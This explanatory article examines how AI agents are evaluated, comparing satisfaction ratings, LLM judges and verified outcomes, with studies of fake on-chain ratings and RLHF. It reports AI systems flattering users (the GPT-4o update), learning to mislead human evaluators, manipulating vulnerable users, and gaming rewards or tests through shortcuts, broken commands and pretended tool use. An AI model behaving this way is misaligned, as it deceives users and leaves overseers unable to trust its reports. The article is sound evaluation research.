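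So far, the feedback part has developed much faster than the checks. The contracts have been live on Ethereum since January 2026, although *AgentValve* (2026), an October paper on payments between agents, still calls ERC-8004 a proposed standard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no validation registry in use on any of them.

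| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove coordination, since unrelated people may get their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than customers giving opinions. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

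Coordinated rating of agents is therefore documented, but its purpose is less clear. Among Ethereum agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, the flagged feedback raised the average score by a median of 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain it lowered the average by a median of 9 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. The lower scores could come from attacks on rivals, or from programs that give every agent a similar middling score. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether anyone lost money by trusting the ratings.

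The incentives favour cheating. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, but a false rating costs so little that a 0.4% rise in that income would cover it. Cheating also carries almost no penalty. The rules stop owners from rating their own agents from the account they registered, but not from other accounts.

Most of the remedies Xiong and colleagues propose would make a false rating more expensive or less effective. Each rating would have to refer to a real payment or task, and reviewers might put down a deposit they would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating. The registry would also limit the influence of accounts with the same funder and use a median instead of a mean, so one extreme score couldn't move the result. Requiring a payment isn't enough by itself, because an owner could pay their own agent and get the money back. It works better where the marketplace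 takes a commission and gives larger contracts more weight, so an owner has to spend real money to gain much influence.

Another approach is to have a neutral organisation rate agents. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes a project with Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, to build an open rating service. The plan is to test agents in simulated and real settings, using an LLM judge, and to secure the ratings cryptographically. The lab describes no results so far. Cryptography can show who issued a rating and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the rating is accurate.

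### When an interested party runs the check

A verified outcome is usually harder to fake than an opinion. To make a shop's database show a $54 refund, someone has to either do the task by issuing the refund or tamper with the records. Tampering is risky because the payment company and the customer's bank also have records. Anyone with the code can rerun a test suite and expose a false claim that it passed. Faking an outcome therefore tends to have a higher cost *C* and a higher chance of detection *p* than giving a false rating.

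Much of this protection disappears if the person who gains from the score also controls the check. The *ERC-8004* draft allows the validator to be a single trusted agent, lets agents hold several roles at once, and leaves rewards and penalties for validators to each validation service. One company could own both the agent and its validator.

The validator may also be checking the wrong thing. One method in the draft, rerunning the agent's job and comparing the results, can confirm that a given program produced a given answer, but an agent that books the wrong flight may well book the same one again.

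Even an honest validator can produce a misleading record if the agent's owner chooses which jobs get checked. Suppose an agent successfully completes 60 of 100 jobs and its owner submits 50 of those. The validator correctly passes all 50, and the agent appears to have a perfect record. If the marketplace had picked 50 of the 100 jobs at random, the validator would have passed about 30.

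## Models trained on human approval

Developers also use ratings to train models, which can widen the gap between approval and success even when every rater is honest. The customer-service panel's ratings were unrelated to success even before anyone trained an agent on them. A model trained to raise such ratings can improve whatever the raters respond to, even if that is not the task.

### From ratings to rewards

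The usual method is **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices by giving each response a score. The language model then writes many new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model scores these responses because training needs far more ratings than people could provide.

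Most reward models assume that a difference in scores determines how often people prefer one response:

probability that people prefer A to B = e^*r* / (e^*r* + e^*s*)

where *r* is A's score and *s* is B's. If people choose A 60% of the time, A's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training can turn raters' slight preference into a model's strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this happens with **sycophancy**, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original version, with a penalty of strength β. With this penalty, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an agreeable response by e^(0.41/β). A model that was agreeable half the time becomes agreeable 60% of the time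 if β is 1, but 98% of the time if β is 0.1.

### When manner is cheaper than correctness

Here is an invented example in which a reward model predicts an agent's star rating:

predicted rating = 2 + 2 × success rate + manner

Success adds 2 stars to a rating, while manner, scored from 0 to 1, adds at most 1. But if each step of training can raise either the success rate by 1 percentage point or manner by 0.05, improving success adds 0.02 stars and improving manner adds 0.05.

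| | Success rate | Manner | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Ten steps on success | 70% | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Ten steps on manner | 60% | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Ten steps on manner, each costing a point of success | 50% | 0.9 | 3.9 |

Training for the highest rating would improve the agent's manner without changing how often it succeeds. The last row shows what could happen if the agent sounded more confident because it had stopped checking its work. It would complete only half its tasks but still be rated higher than the agent that completes 70%.

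Meta, which runs the Meta AI chatbot, saw a real trade-off of this kind. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user would put a heart on a response, which happened to about one message in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tested them on users:

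| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often gave hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

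The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave them. But hearts mostly reflected tone. The helpfulness score isn't a verified outcome either, since it predicts what paid annotators would prefer, so one kind of approval rose while another fell.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

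OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

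That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish a test of the update without the extra signal, so it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because according to the first account, OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models.

Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and had no pre-release evaluation that measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described this as the wrong call.

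The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and usage patterns, and the update had been trained partly on those ratings. A model trained to get more thumbs-up will probably get more in a test, whether or not its advice is better. The testers' impressions were also human judgments, but nobody had trained the model to please those testers.

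By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It added evaluations for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early testing phase for users. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a form of approval, although a single flattering reply is less likely to produce it.

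### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Training on approval may also make mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For each task, people checked the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

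For the reading task, 35 freelancers saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' errors, before and after |
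|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. The third column differs from the false-accept rate because its denominator is wrong answers rather than approved ones. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model's training.

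The trained programming model tended to write tangled code, so evaluators relied on a few quick tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

These results are less general than they seem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut the passages so short that at least 86% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to argue persuasively. The code also truncated about a third of the programming prompts.

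Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, the newer model learned little. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other two set-ups, so their result doesn't show how often people would have accepted the newer model's wrong answers.

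Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source. This is true of many people who rate agents. A customer who sees only the messages about a refund, for example, is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the passage. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about training on ratings from people who can't see the outcome, but poor evidence about how much RLHF misleads people in general.

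### Do people rate flattery higher?

In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to a model that took their side in a personal conflict, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Recognising flattery may do little to reduce its effect on ratings. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) reports that earlier studies found people rate a flattering computer higher even when they know the praise is insincere.

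*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On a benchmark where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

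In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version lower than the plain version, by about 0.6 points for satisfaction and about 0.5 for trust. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the plain one, which already agreed with users often. Yu and Rau (2026) found a similar limit in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*. As a model validated people more, their trust in it and their view of its competence rose at first and then fell.

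The accuracy-first version may simply have sounded colder, since Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately. Their second study is more useful for judging completed work. In it, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and a language model graded the quality of the final emails, which didn't differ significantly between versions.

If too much flattery lowers ratings, training on those ratings should keep a model from flattering the average user to an extreme, but the model could still harm a minority of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Manipulating so few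 users would hardly affect the average rating.

### Better feedback from users

One answer to these problems is to give raters more time, better tools or more expertise. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but made more errors, so more effort within the same limits isn't enough. They had only ten minutes, and an hour might have helped. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a different approach for people who can't judge finished software, in which they give their preferences one decision at a time while the requirements are being written.

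The best evidence that feedback from users can improve an agent's work comes from the Qwen Team (2026). *The Verification Horizon* analysed about 125,000 records of senior software engineers at the team's company working with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Only 3.5% of replies were positive, while 20% were negative. More than half of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the work.

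The team then trained a model to produce more work like the approved parts and less like the rejected parts. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same conversations without the labels. On an internal benchmark, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%. Training on human verdicts therefore raised success as measured by tests. These verdicts were unusually good because experts gave them while trying to finish their own work. They were also mostly specific corrections, which an agent can't easily avoid by being pleasant.

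An agent can also learn to avoid penalties without doing its task. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer agent on how users respond and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But during training, Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. On tasks it was likely to fail, it learned to issue broken commands, because Cursor was discarding examples that contained them. The developers noticed both problems and changed the reward.

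Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but the difficult question is whether the reward does capture that. Their measure of whether edits stay in the code at least depends on what users do rather than how they feel about the agent.

### Training on tests instead

Developers can avoid ratings where a program can check the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers, accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than before.

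However, an agent can also learn to pass a weak check without doing the task. The Qwen Team trained a model to pass coding tests, with and without a monitor that penalised shortcuts such as finding the original fix online. These are the averages on three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
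| **All passes** | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would have picked the model trained without the monitor. The improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the monitor used in training also did the scoring. Some shortcuts may have remained in forms the monitor didn't detect.

Many tasks have no adequate test. To score web pages, the Qwen Team first used a language model that judged screenshots and source code, but the agent learned to get higher scores by writing longer code. A judge that received recordings of the page in use avoided this problem.

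### The mix of signals in 2026

Training on outcomes is now the norm for coding agents. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) calls it "mainstream" and credits verifiable rewards with driving the current frontier. In the coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, the agent gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and no language model judges the work.

Other developers combine several signals. The Qwen Team uses tests for ordinary coding, written criteria and simulated browsing for web pages, and users' replies for everyday work. For large projects, it uses another agent to inspect the code. For Composer 2.5, Cursor adds written feedback on particular mistakes to the final reward. It also uses this feedback for coding style and communication.

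Less is known about how much approval counts in training the leading closed models. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses among the factors in its rewards, but doesn't give their weights.

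## Why satisfaction is ranked below verified outcomes

People who evaluate AI agents often trust a database record over a star rating. An **evidence tier** is the rank given to a kind of evidence based on how much it should count. Putting satisfaction in the lowest tier is an old idea, and its best-known form comes from staff training.

### Kirkpatrick's four levels

In 1959 and 1960, Donald Kirkpatrick divided the evaluation of training courses into four levels. Here they are for an imaginary course on handling refunds:

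| Level | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Whether participants liked the course | A feedback form |
| 2. Learning | What they know or can do at the end | A quiz on the refund rules |
| 3. Behaviour | Whether they work differently afterwards | Refunds handled correctly at the desk |
| 4. Results | Whether the organisation benefits | Fewer repeat complaints |

The higher levels are closer to what the employer is paying for but harder to measure. In American survey data from the 1990s, over 90% of courses collected reactions, about a third measured learning, about 10% measured behaviour and almost none measured results.

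Reactions would be a cheap substitute for the other levels if they predicted them. To find out, Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, combined 111 correlations from 34 studies:

| Measure | Correlation with a knowledge test after the course | Correlation with later job performance |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the course | 0.02 | 0.07 |
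| Judging the course useful | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| All reactions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Knowledge test after the course | | 0.11 |
| Demonstrating the skill after the course | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Whether people liked a course accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in their later performance (0.07²). But their ratings of its usefulness predicted performance slightly better than the knowledge test did, even though learning is a higher level than reaction. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees know whether their workplace will let them use what they learned, which a test can't measure. The correlation for usefulness ratings (0.18) comes from only three studies, so they may not be better predictors than tests. Still, a higher-level measure is not always a better predictor.

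The meta-analysis also can't confirm that reactions are least informative about results, because only three studies reported any correlation with results, and none of those correlations involved reactions.

Averages can hide how weakly the levels are related. *Effectiveness of training in organizations*, by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, reports average training effects of 0.60 to 0.63 standard deviations at all four levels. Courses can please people and improve their work by similar amounts on average, even if the people who were pleased aren't the ones who improved.

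This suggests asking an agent's users whether its work was useful instead of whether they liked it, though that helps only if they know the answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked people directly whether a customer-service agent had succeeded, their answers still poorly predicted the result of the database check.

### What current guidance recommends

None of the guidance below explicitly ranks satisfaction below verified outcomes as evidence. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations comes closest, recommending "deterministic graders where possible, LLM graders where necessary", with human graders used judiciously for extra validation. Deterministic graders are programs that always give the same verdict on the same result.

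That explicit order is for choosing which method to use, and human grading comes last because it is slow and expensive. The order does not rank how believable the methods are. The same guide describes human grading as "gold standard" quality and tells developers to check LLM judges against human experts.

Anthropic's developer page *Define success criteria and build evaluations* advises choosing the fastest, most reliable and most scalable grading method. It lists code first, then human grading, then LLM judges, although it says of human grading, "Avoid if possible."

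The page also recommends grading many tasks automatically, even if the grades are slightly worse, over having people grade a few well. This is good advice if the automatic grader's errors are small. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks. A program that marks one success in ten as a failure will report a success rate of about 72%, however many tasks it grades. An accurate expert who grades only 50 tasks will typically be off by less than 6 points. If the program marks only one success in 50 as a failure, it will report about 78%, and with 1,000 tasks its estimate will usually be closer to the true rate than the expert's.

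The standards bodies don't rank satisfaction against verified outcomes. In January 2026, the American standards institute, NIST, announced draft guidance in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST acknowledges there that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, and asks the public when they are more or less useful than other methods. In an earlier pilot, NIST (2025) combined expert judgments with the perceptions of human testers.

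The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, including the UK AI Security Institute. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgments. It warns that deciding to automate can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. Agent evaluations are outside the paper's scope, but it says that many of its practices apply to them.

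GAUGE, the audit of customer-service agents, has a table of signals a company could use when deciding whether to release a new version. Bodhwani and colleagues list each signal's cost, its rank correlation with success across their twelve set-ups, and its recommended use:

| Signal | Cost per decision | Correlation with success | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the conversation finished | $0 | 0.87 | Every routine change |
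| LLM judge that sees the tool calls | $0.60 | 0.80 | Rough ranking of agents |
| LLM judge standing in for a satisfied or dissatisfied customer | $0.60 | 0.35 | Tone only |
| Verified outcomes | The cost of running the tasks | | Periodic calibration of the other signals |

The table implicitly ranks satisfaction below verified outcomes, because it uses verified outcomes as the standard for judging everything else. Bodhwani and colleagues also advise companies never to base a release on satisfaction alone. But they consider satisfaction and task completion complementary, and want companies to measure both.

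A signal produced by a program can still be unreliable. The check in the first row, whether a conversation finished, worked well on these twelve set-ups because the broken ones mostly cut conversations short. Among the 25 agents in the larger test, only 3.5% of failures were conversations cut short, and the check's correlation fell to 0.51, compared with 0.94 for the LLM judge.

### How much a signal should count

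Bayes' rule gives an exact measure of how much approval should change someone's mind:

odds of success after approval = odds of success before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the judge's approval rate for successful tasks divided by the judge's approval rate for failed tasks. If the ratio is 1, approval is not evidence that a task succeeded.

GAUGE's human panel approved 17 of 64 successes (26.6%) and 23 of 86 failures (26.7%), so the ratio of its approval rate for successes to its rate for failures was 0.99. On the same conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 with access to the tool calls approved 33 successes and 30 failures, a ratio of about 1.5. On the larger pool, the ratio for that kind of judge was about 2.7.

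If an agent was equally likely to have succeeded or failed, the panel's approval would leave the chance of success at about 50%. The LLM judge's approval would raise it to 60% or 73%, depending on which ratio applies. A check that passed 95% of successes and 5% of failures would have a ratio of 19 and raise the chance to 95%.

Calculating the ratio requires verified outcomes, which are often unavailable. Without them, four tests help predict whether a signal is informative: whether it is based on observing the outcome, whether different judges agree on it, whether it stays stable over time, and whether someone with a stake in the result can influence it.

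| | Sees the outcome? | Repeats across judges? | Holds still over time? | Resists interested parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction ratings** | Often not | Sometimes | No, expectations change | Poorly |
| **Expert verdicts** | Yes, if the expert can inspect the work | Well on completion, less well on quality | Partly, standards drift | If the expert is independent |
| **LLM judges** | Only what is in the evidence they receive | Well on large differences, poorly on small ones | Until someone changes the model or its instructions | Partly |
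| **Automated checks** | Yes, but only the parts someone wrote a check for | Yes | Until the task or the correct answer changes | If the agent's owner doesn't control the check |

*Seeing the outcome* is the most important test, because a signal that fails it can pass the others and still be useless. GAUGE's panel members agreed with each other but saw only the messages. Many OpenHands users may have rated code before running it. The programmers in METR's first trial couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

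An automated check can also miss or misread the outcome. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks. Among other faults, the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

Judgments are more likely to *repeat across judges* when the question is narrow. Trained annotators usually agreed about whether an agent had finished its task, but experts often disagreed about which piece of professional work was better. The four LLM judges in GAUGE ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order, but when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the main judge preferred the less successful one 31% of the time. Averaging all four judges' scores did not change this error rate, because the judges tended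 to make the same mistakes.

People struggle to rate consistently over time because their expectations and criteria change. An LLM judge is more consistent, as long as the model stays the same. When Bodhwani and colleagues had LLM judges score conversations again, the scores were close to the originals (a reliability of 0.87 out of 1). But GPT-5.5 is a harsher judge than Claude Opus 4.8, so a company that switched from Claude to GPT could mistake the lower scores for a decline in its agent. Automated checks don't get stricter with experience, but models can memorise the answers, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

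Open rating systems most clearly fail the test of *resisting interested parties*, because false votes and reviews can cost very little. Approval can also become misleading without any cheating. For example, training on users' ratings may have encouraged flattery in the GPT-4o update. An agent asking for its own rating seems to be a smaller problem, because the politeness effect is weak or absent in the larger experiments.

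LLM judges can favour their own makers' models. In GAUGE, Claude Opus 4.8's scores relative to GPT-5.5's were 0.75 points out of 7 higher for Claude agents than for other agents. Automated checks resist this kind of favouritism, but agents can pass them without doing the work, as the Qwen Team's coding model did.

These tests rank satisfaction ratings below a sound check of the outcome, but a person's check can still be better evidence than a program's. If an expert opens the website and sees the right booking, that is better evidence than the result of a program that rejected the agent's answer because it was a full sentence.

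### What human-centred measures can catch

A developer who ranks satisfaction last may stop measuring it. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers that evaluated agents. Technical measures, such as task success or speed, appeared in 83% of the papers, and human-centred measures, such as trust or usability, appeared in 30%. Both appeared in 15%. If the two kinds of measure were independent, about 25% of papers would have had both (0.83 × 0.30), so papers with one kind were less likely to include the other.

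The percentages may be unreliable. The paper reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry ones, which can't average to 83% if every paper belongs to one of the two groups. The "human-centred" category also includes ratings from language models simulating users, so real people were probably involved in fewer than 30% of the evaluations, which strengthens the objection.

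Jafari Meimandi and colleagues argue that this imbalance hides failures that appear after release. Hospital clinicians may ignore an accurate diagnostic tool if they don't trust it or it doesn't fit how they work. The tool would then pass a check of its diagnoses without helping any patients. In another case, a chatbot run by the delivery company DPD swore at a customer, which nobody could discover by searching the company's parcel records.

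Other examples in the paper give weaker support for human-centred measures. McDonald's ended a trial of AI drive-through ordering after errors that included adding 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. A tribunal held Air Canada liable after its assistant gave a customer wrong information about fares. Someone could have caught both mistakes by checking the order or the fare rules. These cases show a need for better checks on realistic tasks, but not necessarily for more satisfaction surveys.

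The paper's remedy is to combine four scores, each between 0 and 1:

effectiveness = 0.3 × technical + 0.25 × human-centred + 0.2 × stability over time + 0.25 × fit with the setting

These are suggested weights for high-stakes uses, to be adjusted for each field. The trouble with adding the scores is that a good experience can make up for failed work:

| | Technical | Each of the other three | Effectiveness |
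|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

If the technical score is the success rate, Agent B fails four tasks out of five and still wins. A company could avoid this by setting a minimum for each score. Anthropic's guide includes this option, which requires an agent to pass every grader instead of reaching a combined total.

Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) make the related argument in *PIPA* that task completion is a poor stand-in for satisfaction because users experience the whole interaction. They score agents on completion and four other qualities, including whether the agent follows the company's policies and makes few unnecessary tool calls. In their human studies, scores for the separate stages tracked improvements in satisfaction better than completion alone did.

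That supports measuring satisfaction separately, since neither satisfaction nor completion can replace the other. But averaging the five scores hides large differences in completion. Gemini 1.5 Flash completed 15% of τ-bench's shop tasks and Llama 3.3 completed 36%, but both had an average score of 0.64.

### Careless work with the right result

A verified outcome can also give false reassurance. An agent might pay the correct refund without checking the customer's identity, and the database would look the same as if it had checked. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should examine how agents reach their results, especially in fields such as medicine and finance. The agents they studied sometimes skipped steps, relied on outdated memory or pretended to have used a tool.

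For each of 20 research tasks, a language model checked the agents' full logs against a written checklist. In one task, the agent had to find a particular Formula 1 race and add up the points scored in the next race by drivers over 28. The model checked whether the agent had looked up the race calendar, the results and the drivers' ages, and whether it had used a program for the addition.

| Agent | Compliance score for this task | Correct answer? |
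|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | No |
| o3-mini | 25 | No |

Following the expected steps doesn't guarantee the right result. The most compliant agent got the answer wrong because it misidentified some of the drivers. GPT-4.1 lost points for adding the numbers itself instead of running a program. Across 15 tasks from an existing benchmark, o3-mini was also much less compliant than GPT-4.1-mini but answered 6 questions correctly, compared with 5 for GPT-4.1-mini.

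Some of those steps may not matter. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the evaluators didn't expect. An agent can add five numbers without a calculator if the total is right, but it shouldn't skip an identity check even when the customer is genuine, because the check protects the shop from fraud.

An evaluator can make the essential steps part of the definition of success, as Anthropic's refund example does with the identity check. Satisfaction ratings wouldn't reveal a skipped check, since a customer is unlikely to complain about it.

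### Work without a correct answer

For some work, human judgment is the best available check. According to Anthropic's guide, what counts as a "comprehensive" research report differs between a market survey and due diligence on a company. The guide treats human consensus as the reference standard where people's views define quality.

A check can also fail an agent for getting the user a better result than expected. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that let it give the customer a better solution than the expected one, and the evaluation marked this as a failure. Whether the airline would agree depends on whether it meant to allow the loophole, so the customer's approval doesn't settle whether the agent succeeded either.

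Descript, which makes video-editing software, uses satisfaction without relying on it for everything. According to Anthropic's guide, Descript evaluates its editing agent on whether it avoids breaking things, does what the user asked and does it well. A program can check for some kinds of damage, but whether an edit is done well is partly a matter of taste. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes how Descript replays real users' projects and uses signs of dissatisfaction to improve its evaluations, so a complaint can become a test for the next version.

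A satisfaction rating is usually weak evidence that an agent did its task, but it can be good evidence that the work was worth having. A verified outcome is better evidence of completion than of value, since records could confirm that an agent built every dashboard a manager requested even if nobody ever opened them.

### A refund, a code change and a condolence letter

| | Was the task done? | Was the work worth having? |
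|---|---|---|
| **Refund** | Payment records and the log of required steps | The customer's view of the service |
| **Code change** | Tests, with an expert looking for what they miss | The maintainer's verdict and later use |
| **Condolence letter** | Names, facts and whether the letter was sent | The sender's and recipient's views |

Ranking verified outcomes above satisfaction works best for judging whether the customer was refunded. If the payment record shows $54 and the log shows the required checks, the customer's star rating doesn't strengthen or weaken the evidence of the refund, although a one-star rating may mean the agent was rude. But if the customer makes a specific complaint, such as writing a week later that no money has arrived, the shop should contact the payment company, because the customer can now see something the shop's database may not show.

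For a code change, a star rating from a user who hasn't run the code ranks below both tests and careful expert review. Tests are the best evidence about the behaviour they cover, but METR's maintainers found bugs and poor design in many patches that had passed, so a careful expert should be able to overrule the tests. If the expert finds a bug, the developer can add a test for it so the next reviewer won't have to find it again. A second opinion would help when the expert just dislikes the design, because no test will settle that question.

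The ranking doesn't hold when the task is to write and send a condolence letter. A program can check that the names are right and that the email went out, and the sender can check that the events the letter describes really happened. These checks don't show whether the letter is kind or sounds like the sender. The sender can judge that better than any automated check, and only the recipient knows whether the letter was a comfort.

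When an agent drafts a condolence letter, the sender's or recipient's approval can mislead. The sender might be moved by a letter that the recipient finds impersonal, and a grieving recipient will probably thank the sender whatever the letter says. A close friend who reads the draft, knew the person who died, and has no reason to flatter anyone could give better evidence than either of them.
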